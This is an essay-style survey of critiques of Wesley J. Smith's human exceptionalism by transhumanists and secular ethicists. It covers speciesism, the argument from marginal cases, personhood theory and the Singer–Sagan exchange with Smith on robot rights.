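# Criticisms of Wesley J. Smith's human exceptionalism from transhumanists and secular ethicists

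## What Smith argues

The American lawyer and author Wesley J. Smith uses "human exceptionalism" to mean the view that all human beings, and only human beings, have the highest moral worth, equally and by nature. Transhumanists, animal-rights philosophers and secular ethicists have disputed this view since about 2004. They object that it is a prejudice in favour of one species, that it excludes persons who are not human, and that it rests on religious premises that Smith denies using.

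Smith, born in 1949, practised law in California's San Fernando Valley from 1976 to 1985, then left the profession for writing and public advocacy. His early books were mostly consumer guides, several written with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In the 1990s he turned to medical ethics, beginning with assisted suicide, which he opposes. *A Rat Is a Pig Is a Dog Is a Boy* (2010) is about animals and takes its title from a remark by Ingrid Newkirk, the head of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). Smith now chairs the Center on Human Exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, a conservative American think tank known mainly for promoting intelligent design, and contributes to the magazine *National Review*.

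Smith said in a 2009 Salvo interview, *The Human Exceptionalist*, that he "may have coined" the term "human exceptionalism". He is not an academic philosopher, and he has made his case in columns, blog posts and interviews over some twenty years. His wording varies slightly among them, and a few of the differences matter.

### The premises

Smith usually starts from a definition with two halves. Only human beings should have rights, he wrote in *What Human Exceptionalism Means* (2014), and only human beings have duties, including duties to treat animals humanely and to leave a liveable world to later generations. So he rejects the common reading on which exceptionalism lets people do whatever they like to nature. Behind the definition stand four premises, which run as follows in words close to his own:

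1. Human worth is intrinsic and equal. Nobody has to earn it by having "talents, traits, or characteristics", as Smith put it in a short statement of the case for *World* magazine.
2. Human beings, alone in the known universe, are moral beings by nature.
3. What counts is the nature of a being, and not the capacities it happens to have at the moment.
4. If human worth did depend on present capacities, universal human rights would be "impossible to sustain intellectually".

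The last three come from a National Review post in which Smith answered a philosopher's defence of infanticide, and two terms make them easier to follow. A moral agent is a being that can understand duties and answer for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet, in any practical sense, a moral agent. Smith illustrates the lack of agency with an elephant that tramples a farmer's crops. In *Just Another Animal?*, his January 2026 Discovery Institute review of Christine Webb's book *The Arrogant Ape*, he wrote that the elephant has done nothing immoral, but that people who did the same damage would have.

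Every species has distinctive traits, but Smith thinks agency and free will are of a different sort because they bear on how a being ought to act. In *You Beast! (Animal Rights & Wrongs)*, a 2010 interview in Salvo, he grants that an elephant's trunk is exceptional too, but says it is only a physical capacity, and that better eyesight doesn't make one person more valuable than another. In a 2012 symposium in the *Human Life Review*, he set out the argument in steps: humans have unique capacities such as moral agency, creativity and rationality; these are moral attributes and not merely biological ones; this uniqueness justifies human exceptionalism; and we can then discuss why humans alone have rights and duties. He intended this argument to persuade readers who have no religious belief.

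Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from unique moral capacities to unique moral worth. Agency explains fairly well why only humans have duties, since it makes no sense to blame a hyena for eating its prey alive. It is less clear why agency should make the lives of agents count for more than other lives, and Smith mostly leaves that to intuition. In the review of Webb, he asks whether killing a squirrel with a car is as bad as killing a child, and says that anyone who finds the child's death a tragedy and the squirrel's merely regrettable is already a human exceptionalist. Nearly everyone will share that reaction, but it doesn't show why they rank the child higher. A philosopher who thinks that worth depends on self-awareness would react the same way, since a child old enough to run into the road is normally self-aware and a squirrel, on most accounts, is not.

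### Nature and present capacity

Smith's main target on this point is personhood theory, the view that full moral status depends on mental capacities such as self-awareness and not on being biologically human. On that view, a self-aware chimpanzee might be a person but a newborn baby might not be. The philosopher Michael Tooley, whom Smith was answering in the *National Review* post, defends a version in which a being has a right to continued existence only if it has conscious states at different times and memories, desires or intentions connect those states. Tooley reached this test by asking what would give an intelligent extraterrestrial a right to life. It couldn't be membership of the human species, so he looked for something that humans and the extraterrestrials share and carrots lack, and concluded that it must be a type of mental life. After surveying the research on brain development,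 he thought it likely that the capacity for thought appears only some time after birth.

Smith replies that Tooley uses the wrong criterion. He argues that an embryo, a child and an old man dying of Alzheimer's disease all have the nature of a moral agent, and that immaturity or injury only keeps some of them from expressing it. An essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American president, likewise argues that every human being has the basic natural capacity to reason and choose, including those "who cannot immediately exercise" it. Philosophers call this the kind argument, because it derives a being's worth from the kind of thing it is.

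Smith's case for equality among humans, the part of his view he cares about most, depends entirely on this appeal to human nature. If moral agency gave worth only to those who can exercise it now, infants and people with severe dementia would be excluded, and Smith would have an argument only for the special worth of competent adults.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* also recognizes the implication for disabled people that Smith raises, and describes it as a kind of blowback from arguments that were mostly about animals or fetuses. It says that if intellectual attributes justify how we treat living beings, it may be acceptable to treat cognitively disabled people in ways that would be unacceptable for others.

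### Worth and consequences

Smith's claim that universal human rights would collapse without human exceptionalism differs from his others because it is about what would happen if people stopped believing in exceptionalism. It could be true even if exceptionalism were false. Smith tends not to separate this claim clearly from the claim that exceptionalism is true.

Smith makes the prediction in two forms. One is a logical argument he borrows from the philosopher Mortimer Adler, whom he quotes at length in First Things' *In Defense of Human Exceptionalism*. Adler reasoned that people who oppose discrimination appeal to the fact that all human beings are equal in their humanity. If humans differ from animals only by degree, no such fact exists, and all creatures simply fall somewhere on a scale of intelligence. The gap between the ablest and least able humans might then be wider than the gap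 between the least able humans and some animals. Anyone who thinks that inferiority justifies harnessing an ox or slaughtering a pig would have the same justification for enslaving or killing less able humans.

The other form is about behaviour. Smith warned in both 2010 and 2026 that if people come to see themselves as just another animal in the forest, they will act that way. As evidence he points to published proposals. In the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *3 Emerging Fields That Threaten Human Equality*, he cites a *Journal of Medical Ethics* article arguing that doctors could ethically kill severely impaired patients for their organs if the family consented or the patient had earlier asked to be a donor. Such articles show that some bioethicists draw the conclusions he fears. They are much weaker evidence about whole societies, and Smith does not compare places where belief in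 exceptionalism is strong with places where it is weak.

Critics have to answer the two claims differently. They can challenge the claim about worth by looking for counterexamples, or by asking why biological kind should matter morally at all. To answer the prediction, they can try to show that human rights have another basis, such as people's interests or what people have agreed to protect. A critic could also accept the whole prediction and still think Smith is wrong about worth, because a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true.

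### What follows for animals, machines and transhumanism

Smith's conclusion about animals depends on a distinction between animal welfare and animal rights. In the 2010 interview, he says supporters of animal welfare accept that people may use animals for food, research and company, but insist that people treat them humanely. He counts himself among these supporters, and gives the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and local pet shelters as examples. Supporters of animal rights, he says, want to end all domestic use of animals, including for meat, wool, honey and laboratory research, and some also oppose keeping pets. He thinks many people who say they believe in animal rights really only want animals to have humane care.

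This narrow definition of animal rights fits the legal scholar Gary Francione, who holds that sentience (the ability to feel) is enough to give an animal a right not to be property. It doesn't fit Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* started the modern movement. Singer is a utilitarian, which means he judges acts by how much happiness and suffering they produce. Smith himself says that Singer is "not technically an animal-rights believer" and that he accepts Parkinson's research on monkeys. Smith's objections to abolishing wool and honey therefore don't apply to Singer, the critic he argues with most, and he has to rely on the claim about human worth instead.

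Smith holds that people owe machines nothing. In June 2026, he wrote in the Discovery Institute's *Peter Singer Criticizes Pope Leo's Encyclical for Embracing Human Exceptionalism* that they owe a computer no more than they owe a hammer. On this view, someone can damage a machine but cannot harm it.

Smith sees transhumanism as a threat to equality. The movement favours using technology to extend human capacities, possibly beyond the human species, and in *The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006) he called its core value "inherently discriminatory and oppressive". He doesn't expect its technical forecasts to come true. In the Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay, he worries that its values will spread anyway, and that people who rank one another by capacities will stop thinking of the unenhanced and the impaired as equals.

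### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Smith's recent writing applies the same premises to new targets. His January 2026 review of Webb uses the two-part definition he gave in 2014. In the 2026 column, he argues that a machine has no more intrinsic moral importance than a toaster, a comparison that already appeared in First Things' *Robots Will Never Be People and Should Never Have Rights* (2009). In mid-2026 he also objected to a lawsuit that asks a state supreme court to recognise elephants as persons, much as he had objected to earlier suits over chimpanzees.

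In these pieces, Smith relies mainly on one reply to his opponents, who often compare the exclusion of animals or machines with the past exclusion of women and of other races. He argues in *Robots Should Not Have "Rights"* (2025), a response to the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan, that those past exclusions were wrong because they treated inherent equals as unequal. Animals and robots, he says, are not our equals, so treating them differently is not unjust. He gives the same answer to Webb in January 2026 and to Singer in June. This answer can't persuade anyone who doubts the inequality, because it assumes the disputed claim about worth.

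"Capacities do matter when distinguishing between us and animals", Smith also writes in the June column, adding that animals feel pain and have emotions, while machines do not. Years earlier he had called present mental capacity irrelevant to the value of a human being. The two statements are compatible if capacities distinguish kinds of being but never rank the members of one kind. That seems to be what he means, since the older *National Review* post already pointed to reason and creativity as marks of human nature. Critics can still use the column's statement, because Smith thinks the capacity to suffer is enough to create duties toward an animal. This makes animals moral patients in his own scheme, although he doesn't use the term.

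Smith can accept that nonhuman life has value, but he reserves the highest worth, along with rights, for humans. A reviewer on the Discovery Institute's *Human Exceptionalism* page, writing about the philosopher Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, finds it "unobjectionable" that most life has at least some intrinsic value. The publisher's description of Smith's 2010 book also refers to the intrinsic worth of animals.

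### The critics

Animal-rights philosophers and their allies, of whom Singer is by far the best known, accuse Smith of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. For example, it is speciesist to think that a pig's pain matters less than equal pain in a human only because the pig is a pig. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word, and critics use it by analogy with racism. In *Beyond Anthropos*, the June 2026 column that provoked Smith's reply, Singer made a related complaint against the pope and asked for a moral vision that includes the interests of every sentient being.

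Transhumanists object that Smith's view would deny rights to enhanced humans, uplifted animals or conscious machines, however similar their minds were to ours. His most persistent transhumanist critic is the sociologist James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small nonprofit think tank that Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2004. The IEET favours human enhancement if it is safe and widely available. Hughes still defended the "gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings" in the IEET newsletter in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), though by then he opposed building wholly alien machine minds.

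Secular ethicists, including Singer, suspect that the argument depends on God. In 2010, Singer and the Polish researcher Agata Sagan wrote in the humanist magazine *Free Inquiry* that some kind of religious view must lie behind Smith's hostility to conscious robots. Smith dismissed this charge as intellectually lazy in *Singer Versus Smith on "Robot Rights" and Human Exceptionalism*.

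## Is it speciesism?

The transhumanist writer George Dvorsky made the charge most bluntly in an April 2006 essay for the IEET, which he also posted on his blog, Sentient Developments. A contributor to the magazine Spiked had accused animal-rights activists of misanthropy, and Dvorsky thought Smith was making a similar complaint about transhumanists. He dismissed Smith's statement that human life has ultimate value "simply and merely because it is human" as a "rhetorical tautology" rather than an argument. He called the attitude behind it speciesism, "one of the worst prejudices of our time".

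The claim that being human gives a life special value isn't strictly a tautology, since Singer can deny it without contradicting himself. The problem is that it is offered without a reason. Angus Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, put the objection better in *Hunting For Consistency* (2008). He compared the claim to saying that men are worth more than women simply because they are men, which assumes a relevant difference without identifying one.

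Smith does offer one elsewhere, which is moral agency. Dvorsky's essay doesn't discuss it, so the essay refutes Smith's slogan but not his full argument. Smith is partly to blame for the confusion because he keeps repeating the slogan. It appears again in his *Relativizing human life*, and in First Things' *"Speciesism" Opens the Door to Bigotry* he writes that moral status "comes with the package of species membership". Taken literally, that is what critics mean by speciesism. His fuller argument is that species membership matters because a moral nature comes with it.

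Dvorsky also argues from history, tracing the idea of dignity to nobles who believed their blue blood set them above other people, and comparing the knowledge gained from animal experiments with what Nazi doctors learned from their victims. He says that we refuse to experiment on unwilling people even when it would save lives, and that the same revulsion should protect animals. But that follows only if an animal's claim against the experimenter is about as strong as a person's, which Smith denies. Evidence that animals feel fear and pain can't settle the matter, since Smith agrees that they do. The history is a good reason to demand a relevant difference from anyone who draws a line, but it can't show that no such difference exists.

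### The argument from marginal cases

Taylor's main argument tests whether any such difference could do the job. Philosophers call it the argument from marginal cases, because it concerns the overlap between animals and those humans who lack the usual adult faculties. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. If all humans and no animals have the highest moral worth, some morally relevant feature must explain why.
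2. A feature gives worth only to the individuals who actually have it.
3. Whichever feature we choose (reason, moral agency, communication, social relations, the capacity for pain and pleasure), some humans lack it or some animals have it.
4. So either some humans lack the highest worth, or some animals have it too.

The third premise is hard to dispute for mental capacities. Requiring moral agency excludes all pigs but also newborns, while requiring only the capacity for pain includes both. Someone could choose human DNA instead, but under the first premise they would have to explain why DNA is morally relevant. Most of the controversy is about the second premise, which Taylor calls moral individualism.

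Taylor illustrates the conclusion with a fictional Transylvanian count who runs an orphanage for severely mentally handicapped children. The count gives them good food, company and medical care, and knows them all by name. He has given up factory-farmed meat on moral grounds, but now and then he hunts one of the children in the park and eats the child for dinner. The narrator is appalled, but he eats animals whose mental lives may be richer than the children's, and he can't immediately explain why the count is wrong and he isn't.

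In an interview that Smith quotes in the First Things article, Singer remarks that most people value a dog's or pig's life less than a normal human's. He asks how they can then give equal value to the life of a human whose intellectual capacities are lower than the dog's, and he thinks they can't. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with "a graduated view that applies to animals as well as to humans".

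Taylor, by contrast, wants to stop treating any being with experiences as a mere means. The argument is compatible with both positions, since its conclusion is only that we can't judge each individual by its own capacities and still hold that all humans have equal worth and all animals have less.

### Smith's answer, tried on four beings

Smith rejects the second premise. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane had called human dignity arbitrary because some people lack rationality and moral agency. In *Denying Intrinsic Human Dignity in Bioethics*, published in First Things, Smith replied with the kind argument, which holds that these attributes belong to human nature even where illnesses or disabilities "impede their expression".

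| | A moral agent now? | Able to become one? | Of a kind that normally has moral agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult human | Yes | Already is | Yes |
| Newborn baby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human who from conception could never develop moral agency | No | No | Yes |
| Adult chimpanzee | No, according to Smith | No | No |

Nobody disputes that healthy adults have rights. Smith's account also fits newborns, who will normally grow into moral agents if other people feed and protect them. But potential alone would be a poor basis for rights. The philosopher Jean Kazez, who reviewed Smith's 2010 book on a personal blog that March, points out that a five-year-old is a potential eighteen-year-old but still can't vote. Smith can reply that he is talking about what the baby already is, not what it may become.

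Smith has much more difficulty with a human who could never develop moral agency, such as someone with a genetic condition that prevents the necessary parts of the brain from ever forming. In Humanize's *Microbes Over People?* (2025), published on the website of his Discovery Institute centre, Smith says that humans are moral agents by nature unless the capacity "has not yet developed" or "has been lost". This person fits neither description. The older wording about disabilities that impede expression is broader, but it is unclear what the disability impedes here, since this person never had the capacity. We can only say that something has gone wrong by comparing this person with how humans usually develop. Smith's case therefore depends entirely on the last column of the table, which is also the only column that separates this person from the chimpanzee.

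The comparison is informative, since we call a human who can never learn to talk disabled but don't say that about a chimpanzee. A reader who commented on Kazez's review recalled the philosopher Tibor Machan making a similar point, that broken chairs are still not monkeys. But the example is awkward for Smith. If chairs are valuable because people can sit on them, a broken chair has lost its value even though it is still a chair. What is normal for a kind can explain why a disability is a misfortune, but Smith still needs a further reason to think it determines an individual's worth.

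Taylor argues that a species isn't conscious and has no moral agency, so it has no agency-based worth to pass on to members who lack agency themselves. This argument works well against the claim that all humans have this worth because most humans are moral agents, but less well against Smith, who says that each individual has a moral nature of its own.

Kazez's objection is aimed at that reply. If a being can have a moral nature whatever its brain can do, then the nature becomes a "very spooky property" with no connection to how the organism functions. Kazez's example is a baby with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms. On Smith's view this baby must have the essence that confers morality and rights, and Kazez doubts that such an essence could ever help anyone decide what to do. (Kazez also traces the argument to the philosopher Carl Cohen, and says that Smith acknowledges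 the debt.)

Evolution makes the boundaries between kinds less clear. Taylor asks whether it would have been acceptable to eat Neanderthals, and whether a community of mixed descent would have rights at 51 per cent *Homo sapiens* and none at 49. Smith could reply that Neanderthals had a moral nature too. That seems sensible, but it makes moral nature the source of worth and species membership only a sign of it.

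Some philosophers have looked for a middle position. Shelly Kagan, who thinks our preference for humans is more than mere prejudice, gives special weight to beings who are persons or could have been. A critic quoted by BioEdge (2025) takes "could have been" to cover only those who have, or once had, the potential to become persons. That reading excludes a human who never had the potential, and it gives a mature fetus's interests more weight than those of some severely impaired adults. A looser reading would include the human in the third row, but then Kagan has to explain why an unrealised possibility should count for so much.

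A different objection, which doesn't depend on claims about natures, is that moral agency shouldn't decide who can be wronged. Someone who tortures an animal may wrong it even though it has no duties, and Smith himself says in First Things' *Straw Man Human Exceptionalism* that "animals are of ethical concern". As he told Salvo in 2010, he reserves rights for humans because only our species can understand what a right is. But newborns don't understand rights either, and Smith thinks they have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* records the same worry about a related theory: why should humans qualify by species alone when everyone else must have particular mental or moral attributes?

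Smith can point out that most people share his conclusion. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports studies in which people gave humans more protection than animals, even when the animals had higher cognitive capacities and even when the humans could no longer suffer. The paper notes that these findings describe what people think but don't justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how much such convictions should count. Some are more certain that severely disabled people are our moral equals than they are of any premise used to argue otherwise, while Singer gives these convictions no presumptive weight.

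The charge of speciesism therefore applies to Smith's slogan but only partly to his argument. He has a reason beyond species membership for ranking humans above animals. For the human in the third row, however, that reason depends on a theory of natures that he asserts far more often than he defends, and without the theory he has only species membership left.

### Unnecessary harm and the 2010 book

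Kazez also believes that humans are special, and so does Singer in one respect. Kazez quotes *Animal Liberation* to show that Singer thinks self-awareness, planning for the future and meaningful relationships affect how wrong it is to kill a being, but not how wrong it is to cause it pain. Smith nevertheless writes in his book that Singer sees humans as having no greater value than animals. Kazez repeatedly suggests that Smith hadn't read *Animal Liberation*.

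Kazez's more important criticism is that very little about the treatment of animals follows from human specialness. Smith's division between animal welfare and animal rights leaves out people who think we may use animals only when we need to. They would rule out alligator shoes and seal-fur hats but could accept some medical research, and meat for people with no better source of protein. This position requires only the premise that we shouldn't cause unnecessary harm, which a human exceptionalist can accept as easily as anyone.

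In The New Republic's *Animal Spirits*, the reviewer David Michael said Smith might have asked whether mistreating animals diminishes our humanity. Smith's reply, *TNR Book Review*, quotes page 3 of his book, where he had written that it does. He also wrote there that people should never make animals suffer "for frivolous reasons", and that abuse is wrong partly because of what the animal suffers. Smith was right to correct Michael, but the passage also brings him closer to Kazez than the rest of his book suggests. They disagree mainly about which reasons are frivolous. Smith defends factory farming because it keeps food cheap. Kazez answers that Americans already eat too much fatty animal food, and that higher prices might even do them good.

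The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar argument in January 2019, in *On Wesley L. Smith on "Human Exceptionalism" in National Review*. Harnad says most people agree that it is wrong to hurt or kill a feeling organism unnecessarily. He considers harm necessary only when vital needs, such as survival or health, conflict, and he defines animal rights as the right not to be hurt or killed unnecessarily. This is much weaker than the abolitionism Smith usually attacks, because it permits self-defence and, presumably, some research. But Harnad's principle covers killing as well as suffering, while Smith mentions only suffering on page 3. Smith thinks people may kill animals humanely for food even when they could eat something else, so he would have to reject Harnad's starting point, and most people who eat meat would have to reconsider it.

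Other reviewers complained about the book's evidence. Michael and Kazez both noticed that Smith relies on industry groups to describe modern farming. Kazez adds that he plays down cruel testing by pointing to reforms that activists won. For example, Smith reassures readers that laboratories now use non-animal tests before the Draize test, in which toxicologists drip irritants into rabbits' eyes, but he doesn't say that protests in the 1970s led to the alternatives. The sociologist John Sorenson, in *The Brock Review*, called the book a "misleading, bad-faith compendium" of propaganda and criticised it for ignoring the environmental damage from factory farms. Taylor (2011), in *Review of Wesley J. Smith's A Rat is a Pig*, found that Smith knew little of the large literature on the moral status of animals.

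The book drew hostility from the right as well as the left. The conservative writer Matthew Scully attacked it in *National Review*, Smith's own magazine, and objected to what he saw as euphemisms about animal experiments. Smith accused him of mendacity in a First Things piece, *Matthew Scully's Mendacity Against A Rat, etc. in National Review*. The reviews also included some praise. Kazez found the chapters on violent activists persuasive, and Michael thought they were the most interesting part. If the complaints about evidence are fair, they are a reason to distrust what Smith says about farms and laboratories, but they have little bearing on whether human exceptionalism is a prejudice.

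### Who is at risk from the idea of speciesism?

In the First Things article on speciesism, Smith also argues that his critics are the ones rationalising discrimination, against the people "least able to defend themselves". He says that bioethicists have already proposed medical experiments on the cognitively disabled, and he repeats his warning about ranking humans by their capacities.

This doesn't caricature Singer's view about the value of lives. In his 2009 paper, Singer openly recommends giving up equality among humans. In *The Discordant Singer*, the Harvard law professor William Alford quotes him as saying that some animals' lives will surely be more valuable than some humans', and argues that Singer's treatment of disability is inconsistent with his concern for the global poor.

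Taylor replies that if a pig and a profoundly disabled child have similar mental lives, we can give the pig more respect without giving the child any less. He also explains how people could still owe the child special care. Parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to the neighbours' children, and perhaps living together in a community creates similar duties among humans. But Taylor thinks these special duties don't allow us to abuse animals, just as they don't allow parents to abuse the neighbours' children.

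This answers Smith's charge in Taylor's case, but anyone who gives every sentient animal the protection we give a disabled child will have to end nearly all harmful animal research, including work on serious diseases. Kazez and Singer don't want to go that far. They then have to explain why researchers may use a monkey but not a human with a similar mind, which raises Smith's question again. Kazez suggests giving such humans "a waiver", which is decent but doesn't explain much. Smith avoids the problem by not judging individuals by their capacities, Singer by rejecting human equality, and Taylor by rejecting the lower status of animals.

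In *The Arrogant Ape*, Webb claims that narrowing the gap in status between humans and animals can help reduce discrimination against gay people, Black people and immigrants, the opposite of what Smith fears. Smith called this "backward" in his 2026 review for the Discovery Institute, but he argued only from what discrimination means and gave no evidence about its causes. *Solidarity with Animals*, a psychological study, cites earlier research in which greater similarity between humans and animals was associated with more concern for human outgroups. This research gives Webb some support, but it is much weaker evidence of how hospitals would treat profoundly disabled patients if doctors stopped believing in equal human worth, which is the case Smith worries about most.

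### Sebo and *The Moral Circle*

*Against Human Exceptionalism*, an essay by the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo, appeared in *Aeon* in May 2022. The journalist Denyse O'Leary quoted it at length on Humanize, a Discovery Institute site. Sebo begins with a version of the argument from marginal cases, arguing that some humans never develop rational reflection, while many animals have memory, self-awareness and some ability to reason about means and ends. He adds that we measure agency by its human form and may be missing forms of self-determination that humans lack. He then argues that even if one human matters somewhat more than one animal, our present priority for ourselves is hard to defend, because there are so many animals and our lives affect theirs so much.

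Sebo says he is criticizing a "moderate" exceptionalism, which holds that humans happen to matter more because of their capacities and relationships. Smith thinks humans matter more by nature, so a survey of animal minds can't refute him, though the point about numbers might still trouble him. O'Leary replied to Sebo's image of humans with their thumbs on the scales by saying that human rights *are* the thumb on the scale. This candid answer comes close to defending partiality for our own species as a good thing.

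In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that any being that can be benefited or harmed is a moral patient and matters for its own sake. Smith says this includes fish, insects, plants, microbes and some AI systems. Sebo thinks we might have a duty to live mainly in service to others, and that we should eventually stop giving ourselves priority. Smith finds this alarming, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also reviewed the book critically in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025).

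Smith makes two main points in his response in Humanize. He says first that Sebo is an exceptionalist without knowing it, because no other species could take on the enormous duties Sebo describes. But this shows only that humans are unusual as moral agents, which Sebo doesn't dispute. Smith doesn't address Sebo's claim that being moral agents doesn't make humans worth more than the beings they owe duties to.

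Smith's other point, that Sebo defines exceptionalism wrongly, is better. Sebo defines it as the view that humans always take priority over nonhumans, individually and collectively. Smith says a human exceptionalist can support the Endangered Species Act, the American law that protects plants and animals, sometimes against human interests. His view therefore doesn't fit Sebo's definition, but it also means that human interests sometimes have to give way. Smith doesn't say when, or how much animal suffering would outweigh a modest human benefit such as cheaper meat.

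## Can there be persons who are not human?

The animals in the dispute over speciesism mostly have simpler minds than an ordinary adult human. Transhumanists are more interested in beings whose minds might equal or surpass ours, such as genetically altered descendants, apes with engineered intelligence and conscious machines. Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, argued that the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience is what matters in a human life, not "biological characteristics like gender, race, or genome". He follows John Locke in defining a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places.

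Hughes bases his argument for nonhuman persons on the history of abolition and women's suffrage. Opponents of both said that Africans and women were biologically incapable of equality with white men. Humanists replied that both groups could think and feel just as white men could, and so were equally entitled to be citizens. Hughes reasons that if those capacities justified equal rights for Africans and women, they justify equal rights for anyone who has them. He therefore calls for rights and citizenship for "all persons, ape, human, posthuman, or machine". A posthuman is a descendant of humans so altered by technology that the word "human" may no longer fit.

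Hughes calls the opposing view human-racism, because it ties rights to biological humanity instead of personhood. His main example in the essay is the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews, not Smith. They wanted a treaty to make inheritable genetic changes a "crime against humanity", fearing that a new species would undermine the basis of human rights. Hughes argues that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for having rights. He takes seriously the claim of great apes, whales and dolphins to "some rough moral parity" with us, and he says that fetuses and the brain-dead, though biologically human, aren't persons and have no interests.

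### Cannon's three complaints

Smith heard Hughes speak at a symposium on enhancement and human rights at Stanford Law School. Transhumanists there proposed ending discrimination by "substrate", what a being is made of, and by "ontogeny", how its consciousness came about. In his 2006 article for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, Smith wrote that transhumanism "explicitly and fervently rejects the intrinsic and equal value of all human life". He reported that Hughes wanted society to cast off "human racism", which Smith explained as the belief that people have equal moral status merely because they are human. He warned that personhood theory would exclude the unborn, infants and the profoundly brain-injured from the moral community, and that this could lead to killing brain-injured people for their organs.

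The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied that June in *The Trouble With Transhumanism ... Antagonists* (2006), accusing Smith of attacking a straw man, misrepresenting what Hughes said, and relying on a slippery slope argument.

The complaint about Smith's account of Hughes mostly fails. Cannon says "human-racism" means the belief that humans are the only potential persons of value, but that is one part of what Hughes condemns, and Smith had reported the other. Smith does leave out the apes and posthumans, which makes Hughes sound as if he objected to equality itself. But the 2004 essay does deny that being human is enough for equal status.

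The straw-man complaint is about half right. Cannon quotes Smith's sentence about "intrinsic and equal value" but responds to a different claim, saying he would leave any movement that rejected the value of all human life. He also concedes that most transhumanists, like most other people, don't view all life as equal, but he means all life, human or not, so this isn't quite an admission of Smith's charge. But Smith attributes the view of one theorist, Hughes, to a whole movement, and he omits much of what Hughes argues. Hughes rejects equality among all living humans, but in the same essay he strongly defends it among persons. He wants institutions that fulfil the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a society that educates, houses and feeds every person.

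Infants are a harder case because Hughes doesn't mention them. A newborn presumably can't think of itself as the same being at different times, so Locke's definition would exclude it. But Hughes also includes feeling among the capacities that give life its value, and newborns feel. Smith could fairly infer from the definition that infants are not persons, but he presented this as settled.

Cannon's strongest objection is to Smith's slippery-slope argument. Smith named no transhumanist who wanted to kill brain-injured patients for their organs, and Cannon knew of none. Hughes's essay mentions only the brain-dead, whom doctors in most countries already regard as dead, while Smith's phrase "catastrophically brain injured" covers many more people. Still, Smith said only that personhood theory *could* lead to such killing, and some bioethicists have argued for taking organs from severely impaired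 patients. Cannon adds that many transhumanists hope to cure brain injuries. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what protection patients have in the meantime.

### Munkittrick, Clarke and Istvan

Smith repeated the charge of inequality for years, and three later opponents prompted new arguments from him. In 2011, Kyle Munkittrick predicted on *Discover* magazine's website that animals, "including humans", would get rights according to "varying degrees of personhood". Parrots, gorillas and dolphins would then have the same rights as a human toddler. Smith objected that the value of human life would become relative. This objection is stronger against Munkittrick than against Hughes's 2004 essay. If personhood is a threshold, everyone above it can have equal rights, whatever their intelligence, but if rights come in degrees, it is hard to see why adults should not be ranked too.

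Smith said in an article that transhumanism would "shatter human exceptionalism". Mind Matters' *Will AI shatter human exceptionalism?* quotes the lawyer Peter Clarke's reply of March 2019 that humans differ from other animals in degree, not in kind. Smith asked what other species builds civilizations, records history, makes music or ponders seizing control of its own evolution, and answered, "Not a one." In Reasons to Believe's *Does Transhumanism Refute Human Exceptionalism?*, the Christian writer Fazale Rana even treats transhumanism as evidence for human exceptionalism, since no other species has made technology to take itself beyond its biological limits. The gap between humans and other species is enormous, but it can still be a difference of degree, and Smith compares us only with the species we know.

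Zoltan Istvan provoked a different argument in 2024 by writing that "morality is defined by the amount of time one has to live". He thought the goal of longer life could justify stealing and even starting wars. In a response quoted in Mind Matters' *Should We Worry About Where Transhumanism Is Heading?* (2024), Smith called transhumanist obsessions "utterly solipsistic", because all that matters in the end is "me" staying alive. This criticism is fair to Istvan's passage but much less fair to Hughes, who in *Beyond The Human Race* looks forward to a political fight to get cheap longevity drugs to rural villages. Selfishness among transhumanists also has no bearing on who counts as a person.

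### The exchange over robot rights

In December 2009, the Guardian published an article by Singer and Agata Sagan called "When Robots Have Feelings", which the Taipei Times (2009) also carried. They argued that our history with animals gives little reason to be confident that we would recognise a conscious robot as more than property. They also cited the cognitive scientist Steve Torrance's point that technologies such as cars and phones spread quickly and with little control, so any mistreatment of conscious robots could be on a large scale.

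Singer and Sagan suggested telling real consciousness from imitation by looking at how a robot's designers had programmed it. If the designers wrote the code only to give the appearance of consciousness, we have no reason to think the robot is conscious. If they gave it humanlike capacities that "might incidentally give rise to consciousness", we have good reason to think it is. This second inference needs more support, because a robot might have those capacities without being conscious.

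Smith (2009) replied the same month, calling the whole idea "fanciful". He argued that robots would not be alive, would have no nature, and would not have free will in the sense that we do. Any morality they displayed would be "programmed morality". A robot that programmed itself to process more and more data would, in his view, be sophisticated but not sentient. In First Things, he concluded in his headline that robots will never be people and should never have rights.

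Singer and Sagan responded to Smith in *Free Inquiry* in mid-2010, asking, "Never? How could Smith know that?" They complained that he hadn't explained what separates living things from nonliving ones, and noted that scientists might soon be able to create a whole living organism. They also suspected a religious motive. They saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have consciousness or free will if human minds came from chance interactions of molecules and millions of years of evolution.

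Smith quoted their reply at length but called its discussion of living things a deflection, because their original article was about machines. That is unfair, since Smith himself had brought up being alive. His main answer was that people would design such machines to mimic consciousness, so whatever looked like reason or free will would be "merely a direct result of programming". He held the same view in a conversation published by Mind Matters (2022), saying that even AI that programs itself will be limited by what humans put in.

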